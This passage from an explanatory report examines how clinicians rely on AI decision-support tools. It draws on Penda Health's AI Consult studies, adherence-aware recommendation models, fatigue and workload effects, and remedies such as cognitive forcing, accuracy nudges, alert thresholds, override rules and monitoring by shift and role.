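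A clinician who reads the tool's advice and changes nothing has used the tool without relying on it. To see what clinicians did with the advice, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records of consultations in which clinicians had asked for the tool's most detailed feedback. In 62%, the AI had not led the clinician to change the notes. It had led to minor changes in 24% and major ones in 13%.

If the reviewed records were typical, the AI changed the notes in about 38% of the consultations in which clinicians used it, or about 18% of all consultations (0.468 × 0.38). An experiment that showed everyone the advice would not measure this difference. It might also produce a rate below 38%, because clinicians may ask for advice mainly when they are unsure, when they are probably more willing to change their minds.

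The unchanged notes are also hard to interpret. They suggest some under-reliance, because the reviewers judged that nearly all of the advice followed local guidelines and that 94% of the responses added something new to the diagnosis. But a clinician could have acted on the advice without writing it down, or decided that an extra possibility was too unlikely to pursue.

The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the Penda records and judged that clinicians had fully or partly adopted them in 67 (58%). That is not far from the 50% of wrong recommendations that participants accepted in Choudhury's experiment. But clinicians at Penda adopted harmful advice in fewer than 5% of all reviewed consultations, while about 26% of the decisions in the experiment followed wrong advice. We would expect roughly this difference if clinicians in both places were about equally likely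 to follow bad advice when they received it, but the experiment contained much more of it.

The two studies defined bad advice differently and involved different people, so the similar percentages may be a coincidence. Agweyu and colleagues also assessed written notes rather than patient outcomes, although follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result. Still, the comparison suggests that an experiment can estimate fairly well how often clinicians follow a wrong recommendation once they have read it, but very poorly how often this happens in a clinic.

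### Why researchers still need controlled experiments

Defenders of controlled experiments can argue that only experiments isolate causes. Staff at Kangemi used the tool twice as often as staff at Umoja 2, but the records can't show whether they were less busy, had a more enthusiastic manager or saw more difficult cases. An experiment can give two groups of clinicians the same patients and the same advice, and vary only how much time they have.

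Experiments also allow researchers to study wrong advice safely. Nobody could deliberately give doctors wrong advice about real patients to see whether they would follow it. Even when a real system makes mistakes, reviewers have to decide afterwards which recommendations were wrong, and the right answer may never become clear. Vinas and colleagues similarly defend their artificial task on the grounds that, because the disease was fictional, differences in physicians' prior knowledge of it could not explain the results.

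Experiments are useful for testing whether a condition can affect reliance on AI, but their percentages are much less useful as forecasts. If a time limit makes pathologists give more weight to AI in a controlled experiment, time pressure is a plausible cause of greater reliance elsewhere too. But a hospital can't use the experiment to predict how many wrong decisions to expect on a Friday night, because that also depends on how often the system errs, whether staff open it and who else sees the patient.

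Researchers can keep some of the advantages of an experiment while clinicians do their normal work. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (2026), Spangler, Morelli and colleagues describe a trial at two Swedish ambulance dispatch sites during periods when there were too few ambulances for the patients who needed one. Patients were randomly assigned to be prioritized either with the help of an AI risk score or in the dispatchers' usual way. The dispatchers were making real decisions during a real shortage, and random assignment made the two groups comparable.

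Such a trial can show whether providing the score improves decisions about which patient gets the first ambulance, but not how the shortage affects dispatchers' reliance on the score, because every patient in the trial was waiting during a shortage. Comparing those decisions with ones made on quieter days would not isolate the effect of the shortage, since the patients and staff might also differ.

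## What do formal models of reliance get wrong when they leave context out?

A formal model of reliance is a set of equations that predicts what clinicians will do with advice and how their patients will fare. Developers can use one to estimate the combined accuracy of a clinician and an AI system, or to choose what advice to show and when. Hospitals can use one to estimate harm before they install the software. All of these uses require an estimate of how often clinicians follow the advice. That estimate has to come from an experiment, which may not reflect practice, or from the records of a particular hospital.

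Models that assume clinicians accept AI advice at the same rate in every situation can go wrong even when that rate is a correct average. This happens when acceptance varies with something else that matters, such as how often the AI is wrong or whether a colleague has already acted.

### Doctors who follow only some of the advice

Designers of software that recommends treatment usually choose the best plan assuming doctors will carry out all of it. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) asked what the software should recommend when doctors will carry out only part of it.

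They used a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a series of decisions. At each step the patient is in one of several states, such as stable or deteriorating. The doctor chooses a treatment, which has an immediate benefit or cost and changes the patient's chances of moving to each of the other states. A policy is a rule that gives a treatment for every state. The model contains two policies, the doctor's usual practice and the software's recommendations, and a number θ (theta) between 0 and 1 called the adherence level. What the doctor does is a mixture of the two:

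actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual practice

If θ is 0.7, the doctor follows the software 70% of the time and otherwise treats the patient as she would have without it.

The main result is that advice can be best when doctors always follow it but worse than no advice when they follow it only sometimes. Suppose the software recommends a two-step treatment that the doctor never uses in her usual practice. If she starts it but doesn't follow the advice at the second step, she makes the wrong choice out of habit. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's version of this example, usual practice scores 0.50 and following all the advice scores 0.55. If she follows each recommendation half the time, their formula gives a score of 0.275, because a quarter of the time she starts the new treatment and then mismanages it. She has to follow the advice more than 95% of the time to do better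 than she would without the software.

They propose including θ when calculating the recommendations. In this example, the software would then recommend usual practice unless the doctor was very likely to follow both steps. In the model, advice calculated this way never does worse than usual practice.

The effect of ignoring partial adherence depends on what doctors usually do. In a simulation with five levels of illness and three drug doses, ignoring it lowered the score by up to 6.52% of the achievable total if doctors usually gave everyone the low dose. The loss was at most 0.97% if they usually gave the medium dose, and close to zero if they usually gave the high dose. The patients were invented, so these percentages are not forecasts for any hospital.

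### What the adherence level leaves out

The basic model assumes that the designers know θ and that it is the same for every patient. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet relax both assumptions. They let θ depend on how far the recommendation departs from usual practice and on the patient's condition, since doctors may be less willing to follow software when a patient is critically ill. If the designers know only a range for θ, the cautious choice is to plan for the lowest value.

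That advice about caution also depends on the assumption that the software's recommendations are the right ones given how often doctors follow them. The model therefore covers doctors who depart from good recommendations, but not doctors who follow bad ones. A hospital that wants to estimate the harm from wrong sepsis alerts should instead plan for the highest plausible rate of acceptance.

A single acceptance rate also hides clinicians' ability to tell good advice from bad. In Choudhury's experiment, participants accepted 66% of all recommendations but only half of the wrong ones. A model that applied the 66% rate to every recommendation would have predicted that participants accepted about 493 wrong ones, but they accepted 374.

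The model's treatment of time may matter even more on a ward. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that their mixture is equivalent to a doctor who decides at random, at each step, whether to follow the software. Their proof requires each decision to be independent of the next, and they leave open what happens when decisions are linked. A doctor's decisions probably are linked on a crowded twelve-hour shift, because the same pressure affects all of them.

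The conclusion can reverse if the doctor's decisions in the two-step example are linked. Suppose she follows both recommendations for half of her patients and neither for the other half. Her adherence level is still 0.5, but her average score is now 0.525, slightly better than usual practice, because she never starts the new treatment and then abandons it. Two hospitals with the same adherence level could therefore get opposite results from the same software.

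### Models in which people tire or learn

Other models let the clinician change. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) presents an algorithm that estimates a person's adherence level from how often they follow its recommendations, so the designers need not know it in advance. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that this kind of learning is limited because, when the software recommends what the doctor would have done anyway, nobody can tell from her action whether she followed it.

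Some models make reliance depend on experience with the system. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice, and may revise the decision. She then learns whether she and the AI were right, and her trust changes accordingly. *When To Seek Help* (2024) treats the trust of people supervising a robot as a hidden state that shifts over time. It found that the model's estimates of trust rose with people's own ratings. On a ward, though, clinicians' reliance on AI can differ from their trust in it, and they may never learn whether the advice was right.

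*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a person who supervises a machine that recommends, for example, whether to perform a biopsy. If the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor overrules it, she gets no result to show whether the recommendation was right. Under some conditions, even a perfectly rational doctor never finds out whether the machine is better than she is, and continues to overrule it some of the time. As ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* explains, she may do this without mistrusting machines, because the context of her work can prevent her from learning. A model that attributed every override to dislike of algorithms would predict her behaviour badly if the hospital started giving her feedback.

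Two recent models that account for fatigue come from research on learning to defer, in which software decides case by case whether to answer itself or pass the case to a human. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a human whose accuracy improves during a short warm-up and then falls as she handles more cases. On four sets of images, software that tracked her workload was more accurate than software that assumed her performance was constant.

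Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, simulated a radiologist whose accuracy on chest X-rays changes over a working week. The radiologist and software together did better when the software accounted for time (AUROC 0.837) than when it did not (0.792). The researchers took the pattern of decline from a study of tired radiology residents but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain is probably larger than a hospital would see.

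Accuracy can change substantially within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a test in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. But neither fatigue model describes reliance itself, because the human in each model never sees the AI's answer. The models therefore can't predict whether a tired clinician would accept that answer.

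A model by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2020) gives a reason for caution about filling this gap with the assumption that clinicians under pressure check less. In the model, people have limited attention and decide how much effort to spend on a decision. Machine input, even when highly accurate, can lead them to spend more effort, and this happens when time pressure or multitasking constrains them most. Nobody has shown that clinicians behave this way, but the experiments on time pressure don't support a uniform rule either.

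### Averages that hide the crowded shifts

A model that leaves out workload can miss a lot. Suppose half of a hospital's cases fall on calm shifts and half on crowded ones. The AI is wrong more often on crowded shifts, perhaps because staff have entered fewer observations, and nurses also accept more of its wrong advice.

| | Calm shifts | Crowded shifts | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the AI is wrong | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
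| Wrong advice that nurses accept | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Cases that end in an accepted error | 1% | 5% | 3% |

A model fitted only to calm shifts predicts that clinicians will accept AI errors in 1% of cases, a third of the true figure. An experiment with unhurried volunteers could lead to the same underestimate.

A model that uses the average rates does much better but still underestimates accepted errors. It predicts them in 7.5% × 35% = 2.625% of cases, or about 262 in 10,000, when the actual rate is 3%, or 300 in 10,000. The missing 0.375 percentage points are the covariance of AI error and acceptance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. On crowded shifts, the AI's error rate is 2.5 points above its average and the acceptance rate is 15 points above its own. On calm shifts, both are below average by the same amounts. The product is 0.025 × 0.15 = 0.00375 in both cases,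 or 0.375 percentage points.

The same averages can also overstate the harm. If nurses accepted 50% of wrong advice on calm shifts and 20% on crowded ones, accepted errors would make up 2.25% of cases, less than the averages predict. The hospital can't know whether its model overstates or understates the harm without measuring acceptance on both kinds of shift. If either the AI's error rate or the nurses' acceptance were the same on both, the covariance would be zero and the averages would give the right answer.

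The hospital could avoid this problem by pooling the wrong advice from both kinds of shift. It would then find that nurses had accepted 40% of it, because two thirds of the wrong advice came on crowded shifts. Multiplying 7.5% by 40% gives the correct 3%. But this works only while the mix of shifts stays the same. If 80% of cases fell on crowded shifts in winter, accepted errors would rise to 4.2% of cases, while a model with the 40% rate would predict 3.6% even if it used the AI's correct new error rate. The hospital also couldn't tell from the single rate that five out of six accepted errors happened on crowded shifts under the original mix.

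### A nurse's response and a physician's

Leaving out a colleague can cause a larger error. Suppose, again as an invented example, that a nurse acts on 70% of sepsis alerts by examining the patient and phoning the physician. The physician starts the recommended treatment in 80% of cases after the nurse has acted and in 30% of cases when she has not. The overall rate is:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.09 = 0.65

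Researchers who studied only physicians whom a nurse had just phoned would find that 80% of alerts led to treatment. A hospital that used this figure for its predictions would overestimate the number of patients treated by 15 per 100 alerts.

A model that includes the nurse can describe the hospital correctly and still be wrong about the effect of a change. If she acted on 90% of alerts, the equation would give a treatment rate of 75% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3), but that holds only if her call changes the physician's response. As in the sepsis alert study by Ayvaci and colleagues, the nurse may act mainly on patients who look ill, whom the physician would have treated anyway. If that explained the whole difference between the 80% and 30% treatment rates, extra calls would leave the overall rate at 65%.

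### When a simple model is good enough

Statisticians reasonably object to adding all this context because each new variable requires data. A model with too many variables for its data can predict worse than a simpler one because it fits random variation as if it were a real pattern.

Suppose the hospital in the shift example has records of 1,000 cases, half from each kind of shift. It would expect only 75 pieces of wrong advice, enough to estimate a single acceptance rate for wrong advice to within about 11 percentage points. Separate rates for calm and crowded shifts would have margins of about 16 and 14 points, which is probably just enough to detect the difference between 20% and 50%. If the hospital divided the same records among the 16 combinations of time pressure, workload, team and accountability, it would have about five pieces of wrong advice for each, and the margins would exceed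 40 points, making the rates almost useless.

With 1,000 cases, the estimated overall share of accepted errors is uncertain by about one point either way. The 0.375 points that the averages miss is smaller than that margin, but the two points that the calm-shift model misses is larger. For a hospital with few data, collecting them from a fair mix of shifts therefore matters more than modelling how the shifts differ.

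The work on tired experts also suggests that a simple measure of context can be enough. Mou and colleagues tested their method on recorded answers from three people who had labelled everyday photographs. For one of them, allowing for time seemed to improve accuracy by 0.8 points, but 200 answers were too few to distinguish this from chance. In simulations of the same three people, most of the software's benefit came from tracking how far into the session the person was. Withholding feedback on the person's recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points, though feedback mattered more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. A hospital might learn more from the time of day and the number of patients per nurse, which it already records, than from an elaborate model of each nurse's state of mind.

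Grand-Clément and Pauphilet defend simplicity on different grounds. Doctors depart from advice for many reasons, including better information and dislike of algorithms, and a model built around the wrong reason could mislead. Their model therefore uses a single number and does not assume why doctors deviate.

They also identify situations in which designers can ignore adherence when choosing what to recommend. One is a series of decisions in which treating one patient does not affect the next. The best recommendation is then the same whether doctors follow it 90% or 30% of the time, although patients benefit less at 30%. Alerts may not qualify, because a nurse who receives a useless one may be quicker to dismiss the next. Another is when doctors follow nearly all the advice. In the drug simulation, the plan designed for perfect adherence remained the best as long as doctors who usually gave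 the low dose followed it at least 82% of the time. For doctors who usually gave the high dose, the threshold was 20%. A rough estimate of adherence is enough if it is safely above the threshold.

Predicting harm is more demanding because it depends on the size of the rate, not just which side of a threshold the rate falls on. A single rate is good enough if it comes from the same kinds of staff, patients and shifts the hospital wants to make predictions about. Using one is risky when the hospital moves the software to another ward, cuts staffing at night or changes who has to approve an override. The hospital can test whether a single rate is enough with little effort, by fitting the model to its day shifts and checking whether it predicts what happened on the night shifts. If it does not, the hospital has a reason to add workload to the model and a rough estimate of the error from leaving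 it out.

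## What changes to work and rules could improve reliance?

A hospital can try to improve reliance by changing how the software presents its advice, how staff work or what the rules say. A good remedy makes clinicians accept wrong advice less often, doesn't make them reject right advice more often, and fits in the time they have. Many studies measure only one of these three things. For example, a remedy that led nurses to dismiss every sepsis alert would end over-reliance on the alerts but would delay treatment for patients with sepsis.

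Researchers have mostly tested changes to the software. Changes to staffing, authority and rules would address time pressure, teamwork and accountability more directly, but most are still only recommendations.

| Remedy | Acceptance of wrong advice | Acceptance of right advice | Cost in time | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Lower | Perhaps slightly lower | None in one small study, though some doctors expected delays | Lay people and small groups of clinicians |
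| Accuracy ratings beside the advice | Unclear, though overall scores rose | Unclear | Probably small | 72 physicians reading written cases |
| Better-timed alerts with coaching | Unknown | Higher | Between none and 3.4 minutes per visit | Clinical officers in Kenya |
| A second person | No lower | Unknown | The second person's time | Simulated flight crews |
| Protected time, recorded reasons, named responsibility, monitoring | Unknown | Unknown | Varies | Mainly recommendations |

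### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early study of the idea with AI advice, tested it with 199 online participants in the United States, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In some versions of the task, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In others, participants had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

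When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. Forcing only partly solved the problem, since participants found the right ingredient for these meals 27% of the time with forcing and 49% of the time with no AI. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

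Across all the meals, participants found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right, with accuracy falling from about 72% to 67%. This drop could be due to chance, but it would matter with a more accurate AI. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right, so the gain and loss would cancel out if the AI were wrong about a fifth of the time. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost four points. It could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did much more harm than rejecting right advice.

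Studies of clinicians are smaller. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues with 19 radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often and took no longer. But agreeing less often is an improvement only if the AI was wrong in those cases.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also lead clinicians to underuse good advice. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues with 70 clinicians, compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI came first and 82% when it came second, a difference that could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%). The AI alone scored 87%, so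 keeping their own first answers was probably a bigger risk for clinicians than following the AI's mistakes. This fits the anchoring account, in which people stay close to whichever answer came first.

### The ophthalmologists' objection

Bach and colleagues asked six ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark what they thought of similar steps. The hospital uses AI to find signs of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Patients wait there for their results, and the doctor on duty finishes each screening within an hour of receiving the images.

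The researchers built a prototype that hid the AI's findings until the doctor had recorded an assessment. Doctors who found an abnormality also had to record their reasons before they saw the AI's findings. If a doctor found nothing but the AI had found something, the prototype showed the AI's finding and let the doctor look again.

Three of the ophthalmologists expected these steps to improve accuracy but slow them down. The other three doubted their diagnoses could get more accurate. One doctor said "efficiency is king today", and another rejected the written reasons because they would prolong the work. Two doctors used the AI's colour labels to get through healthy-looking images quickly, and would lose that shortcut. The other four did not mind losing the labels, mostly because they ignored the AI or looked at it only after examining the images themselves. Hiding the AI's answer would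 therefore add the most work time for the doctors whose reliance it was meant to reduce.

Four of the six doctors thought that a second look after a disagreement would help most. It adds little work, because it interrupts the doctor only when the AI has found something the doctor has not. But it protects only against missed disease, not false alarms. Some said the AI mistook harmless pigment for disease, and a tired doctor might accept such a mistake on the second look.

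The ophthalmologists only walked through the prototype, so Bach and colleagues could not measure its effect on accuracy or time. They suggest using such steps periodically instead of on every case, which would reduce the burden on clinicians. One doctor liked the idea of an occasional prompt to start thinking for himself again during hours of screening.

### Warning physicians about doubtful advice

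Training does not seem to be enough to protect physicians from wrong AI advice. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

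A nudge steers people by changing how choices are presented, without removing any option. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. According to ClinicalTrialsFinder's copy of the registry entry, participants had to be registered doctors in Pakistan with at least ten hours of training in using a language model. Each participant worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

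The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Reviewers then scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The group that saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

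That interval includes both a very small benefit and a large one. The score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether physicians rejected more errors, used more good advice or did both. Qazi and colleagues do not mention a time limit in their abstract, so the result is at best indirect evidence about physicians in a hurry. It also comes from a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

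A traffic light takes a second to read, which makes it more practical on a busy ward than a written justification. But a hurried physician might treat a green light as a reason not to check, and would then miss any mistake that the other models shared with ChatGPT. Models may also detect an error planted by researchers more easily than one the models would make themselves, so the traffic light could work less well with ChatGPT's natural errors.

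### Better-timed alerts at Penda Health

Clinicians at the Kenyan company Penda Health had to press a button to get advice from a language model, and many consultations went ahead without it. In January 2025, Penda introduced AI Consult, a version that checks the notes in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company chose when the tool should interrupt.

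Penda first tried checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The final version checks the notes each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis, and responds in under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but she can still keep her decision. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for missing details of a patient's history, so Penda made the criterion for those alerts more lenient.

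Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software recorded its alerts without showing them. The study covers nearly 40,000 visits from January to April 2025. At first, the tool seemed to change little, as between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert.

Starting in March, Penda actively promoted the tool. Branch managers and respected colleagues explained it and coached clinicians one to one. Each clinician also learned how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

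Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of the notes. In the first month, they found 4% fewer treatment errors and 6% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it, differences small enough to be chance. During the period of active promotion, the reductions were 13% and 16%. The promotion may explain the improvement, but Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable, and clinicians had had more practice with it. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap, so the improvement itself may be chance.

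Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts could also encourage over-reliance, because they can improve their rank by obeying wrong alerts as well as right ones. The reviewers found no clinically meaningful treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment. One clinician complained that prescribing injections triggered red alerts even after they had noted that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

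Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, which is roughly 48 extra minutes of a clinician's time per treatment error prevented. The tool also prevented other kinds of error in that same time.

OpenAI had an interest in a good result because it makes the language model behind the tool. It also funded the study, took part in the analysis, selected the reviewing physicians and employs several of the paper's authors. The reviewers did not know which clinicians had the tool, which is an important safeguard, but they judged care from the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. When Penda telephoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a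 difference that could be due to chance. In *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), OpenAI says that model performance "is no longer the limiting factor". It sells models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### The randomised trial that followed

A later trial of AI Consult had funding from the Gates Foundation, although Penda staff were again among the authors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was consistent with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval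 0.55 to 1.08).

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, says in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failures are so rare in primary care. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool may add less time to consultations than the earlier study suggested.

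Clinicians still left much of the advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. The main problem at Penda was therefore under-reliance, which better timing and coaching seem to have reduced. The studies provide much less evidence on whether clinicians also followed more of the tool's mistakes.

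### Fewer alerts or more time to check them

Hospitals can also reduce the number of alerts. Suppose a ward gets 100 sepsis alerts a week, 12 of them right, and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. If the nurses have time to check only half, and can't tell which alerts are more likely to be right, they will find about six of the 12 patients. Now suppose a stricter threshold removes 60 alerts, two of them right. The nurses can check all the remaining 40 in less than seven hours and find ten patients.

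On a quiet ward, where nurses could have checked all 100 alerts, the stricter threshold would do harm because they would find 10 patients instead of 12. Giving nurses the full 17 hours as protected time would avoid this loss by letting them examine every patient the software flagged. This would take about two extra nursing shifts a week, and trials that measure the benefits are hard to find.

More accurate alerts may not be enough if clinicians receive too many of them. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) cites a study by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate.

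Sending advice to someone who can act on it should help when the obstacle is authority, as it was for the emergency nurses in Leiden who could not admit patients. The SEPTIC trials test this directly by varying who receives a sepsis alert. A hospital could instead give nurses more authority, for example by letting them order blood tests when their own examination supports the alert. This would save a telephone call but remove a doctor's chance to stop a wrong alert.

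In double reading, two clinicians read the same scan, which takes a second clinician's time on every case. If the second reader sees neither the AI's answer nor the first reader's, double reading should catch the AI's mistakes more often than the two-person flight crews caught their automation's mistakes. Hospitals might also adopt it because mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice.

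Some researchers have instead studied whether AI can replace the second reader. *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection* compares double readings from 2019 and 2020 with readings by the original junior radiologists, who reread the same scans with AI in 2024. By then they had several more years of experience, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the AI. It also does not test whether a second person would catch errors the AI caused.

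### Rules for overriding advice

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians' role as shifting from decision-maker to "AI reviewer". It notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental effort, but clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit. AHRQ calls for an effective partnership between people and AI, which is a goal rather than a tested remedy. Modi proposes more specific changes, including clear authority over decisions, overrides that need little paperwork, and monitoring of clinicians' workload as well as the software's accuracy. Modi suggests that hospitals try such changes for three to six months before expanding them, but does not report a trial.

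A right to override AI advice would help nurses like Melissa Beebe, who believed she could face discipline for rejecting a sepsis alert. Many proposals would add a duty to record a reason, which might make a nurse reconsider before dismissing a correct alert. But if she has to give a reason only when she rejects the advice, accepting it becomes the easier choice. Modi warns that tracking overrides can lead to "defensive reliance on AI", in which clinicians follow advice to protect themselves.

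A hospital could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of decisions, whether the clinician accepted or rejected the advice. If it sampled one in ten of the ward's 100 weekly alerts, and each reason took 30 seconds to write, writing them would take five minutes a week in total. Nurses would know in advance that they might have to explain any decision, and would have less reason to think that the hospital preferred one answer. Accountability made people think harder under these conditions in Tetlock's experiments, although the experiments did not involve sepsis alerts.

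Someone also needs to be responsible for the tool. Beebe could see that the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia, but she could not correct it. A named person could collect reports of such errors, change the alert threshold and switch the system off if it became unsafe. This works only if that person has the authority to do those things, and isn't just there to take the blame when the tool fails.

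### Monitoring reliance by shift and role

To monitor reliance, a hospital needs to measure how much wrong AI advice its staff accept and how much right advice they reject. It should measure both separately for day and night shifts, crowded and quiet periods, and nurses and doctors.

The main obstacle is the number of cases that someone has to review. A hospital needs about 96 pieces of wrong advice to estimate how often staff accept wrong advice, to within ten percentage points. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, that means reviewing about 1,900 cases from the night shift and as many from the day shift. If only 12% of sepsis alerts are right, about 110 alerts would include enough wrong ones, but the hospital would need about 800 to estimate equally precisely how often staff dismiss right ones. Most hospitals could compare two or three groups this way, but not every combination of shift,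 crowding and role.

In Penda's study, the software recorded alerts even for clinicians who could not see them, so the company knew what clinicians would have done without the advice. A hospital could similarly run a new system with its alerts hidden for a few weeks before launch and record how quickly staff treated the patients it flagged, by day and by night. Without this baseline, the hospital could mistake a nurse who was about to call the doctor anyway for one who relied on the alert.

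How the hospital uses the results also matters. If it ranks individual nurses by how often they override alerts, they may start accepting advice they believe is wrong. Results grouped by shift and role are less threatening and probably more useful. If night staff accept twice as much wrong advice as day staff, the hospital can first check how many patients each nurse has and whether there is a doctor she can call.
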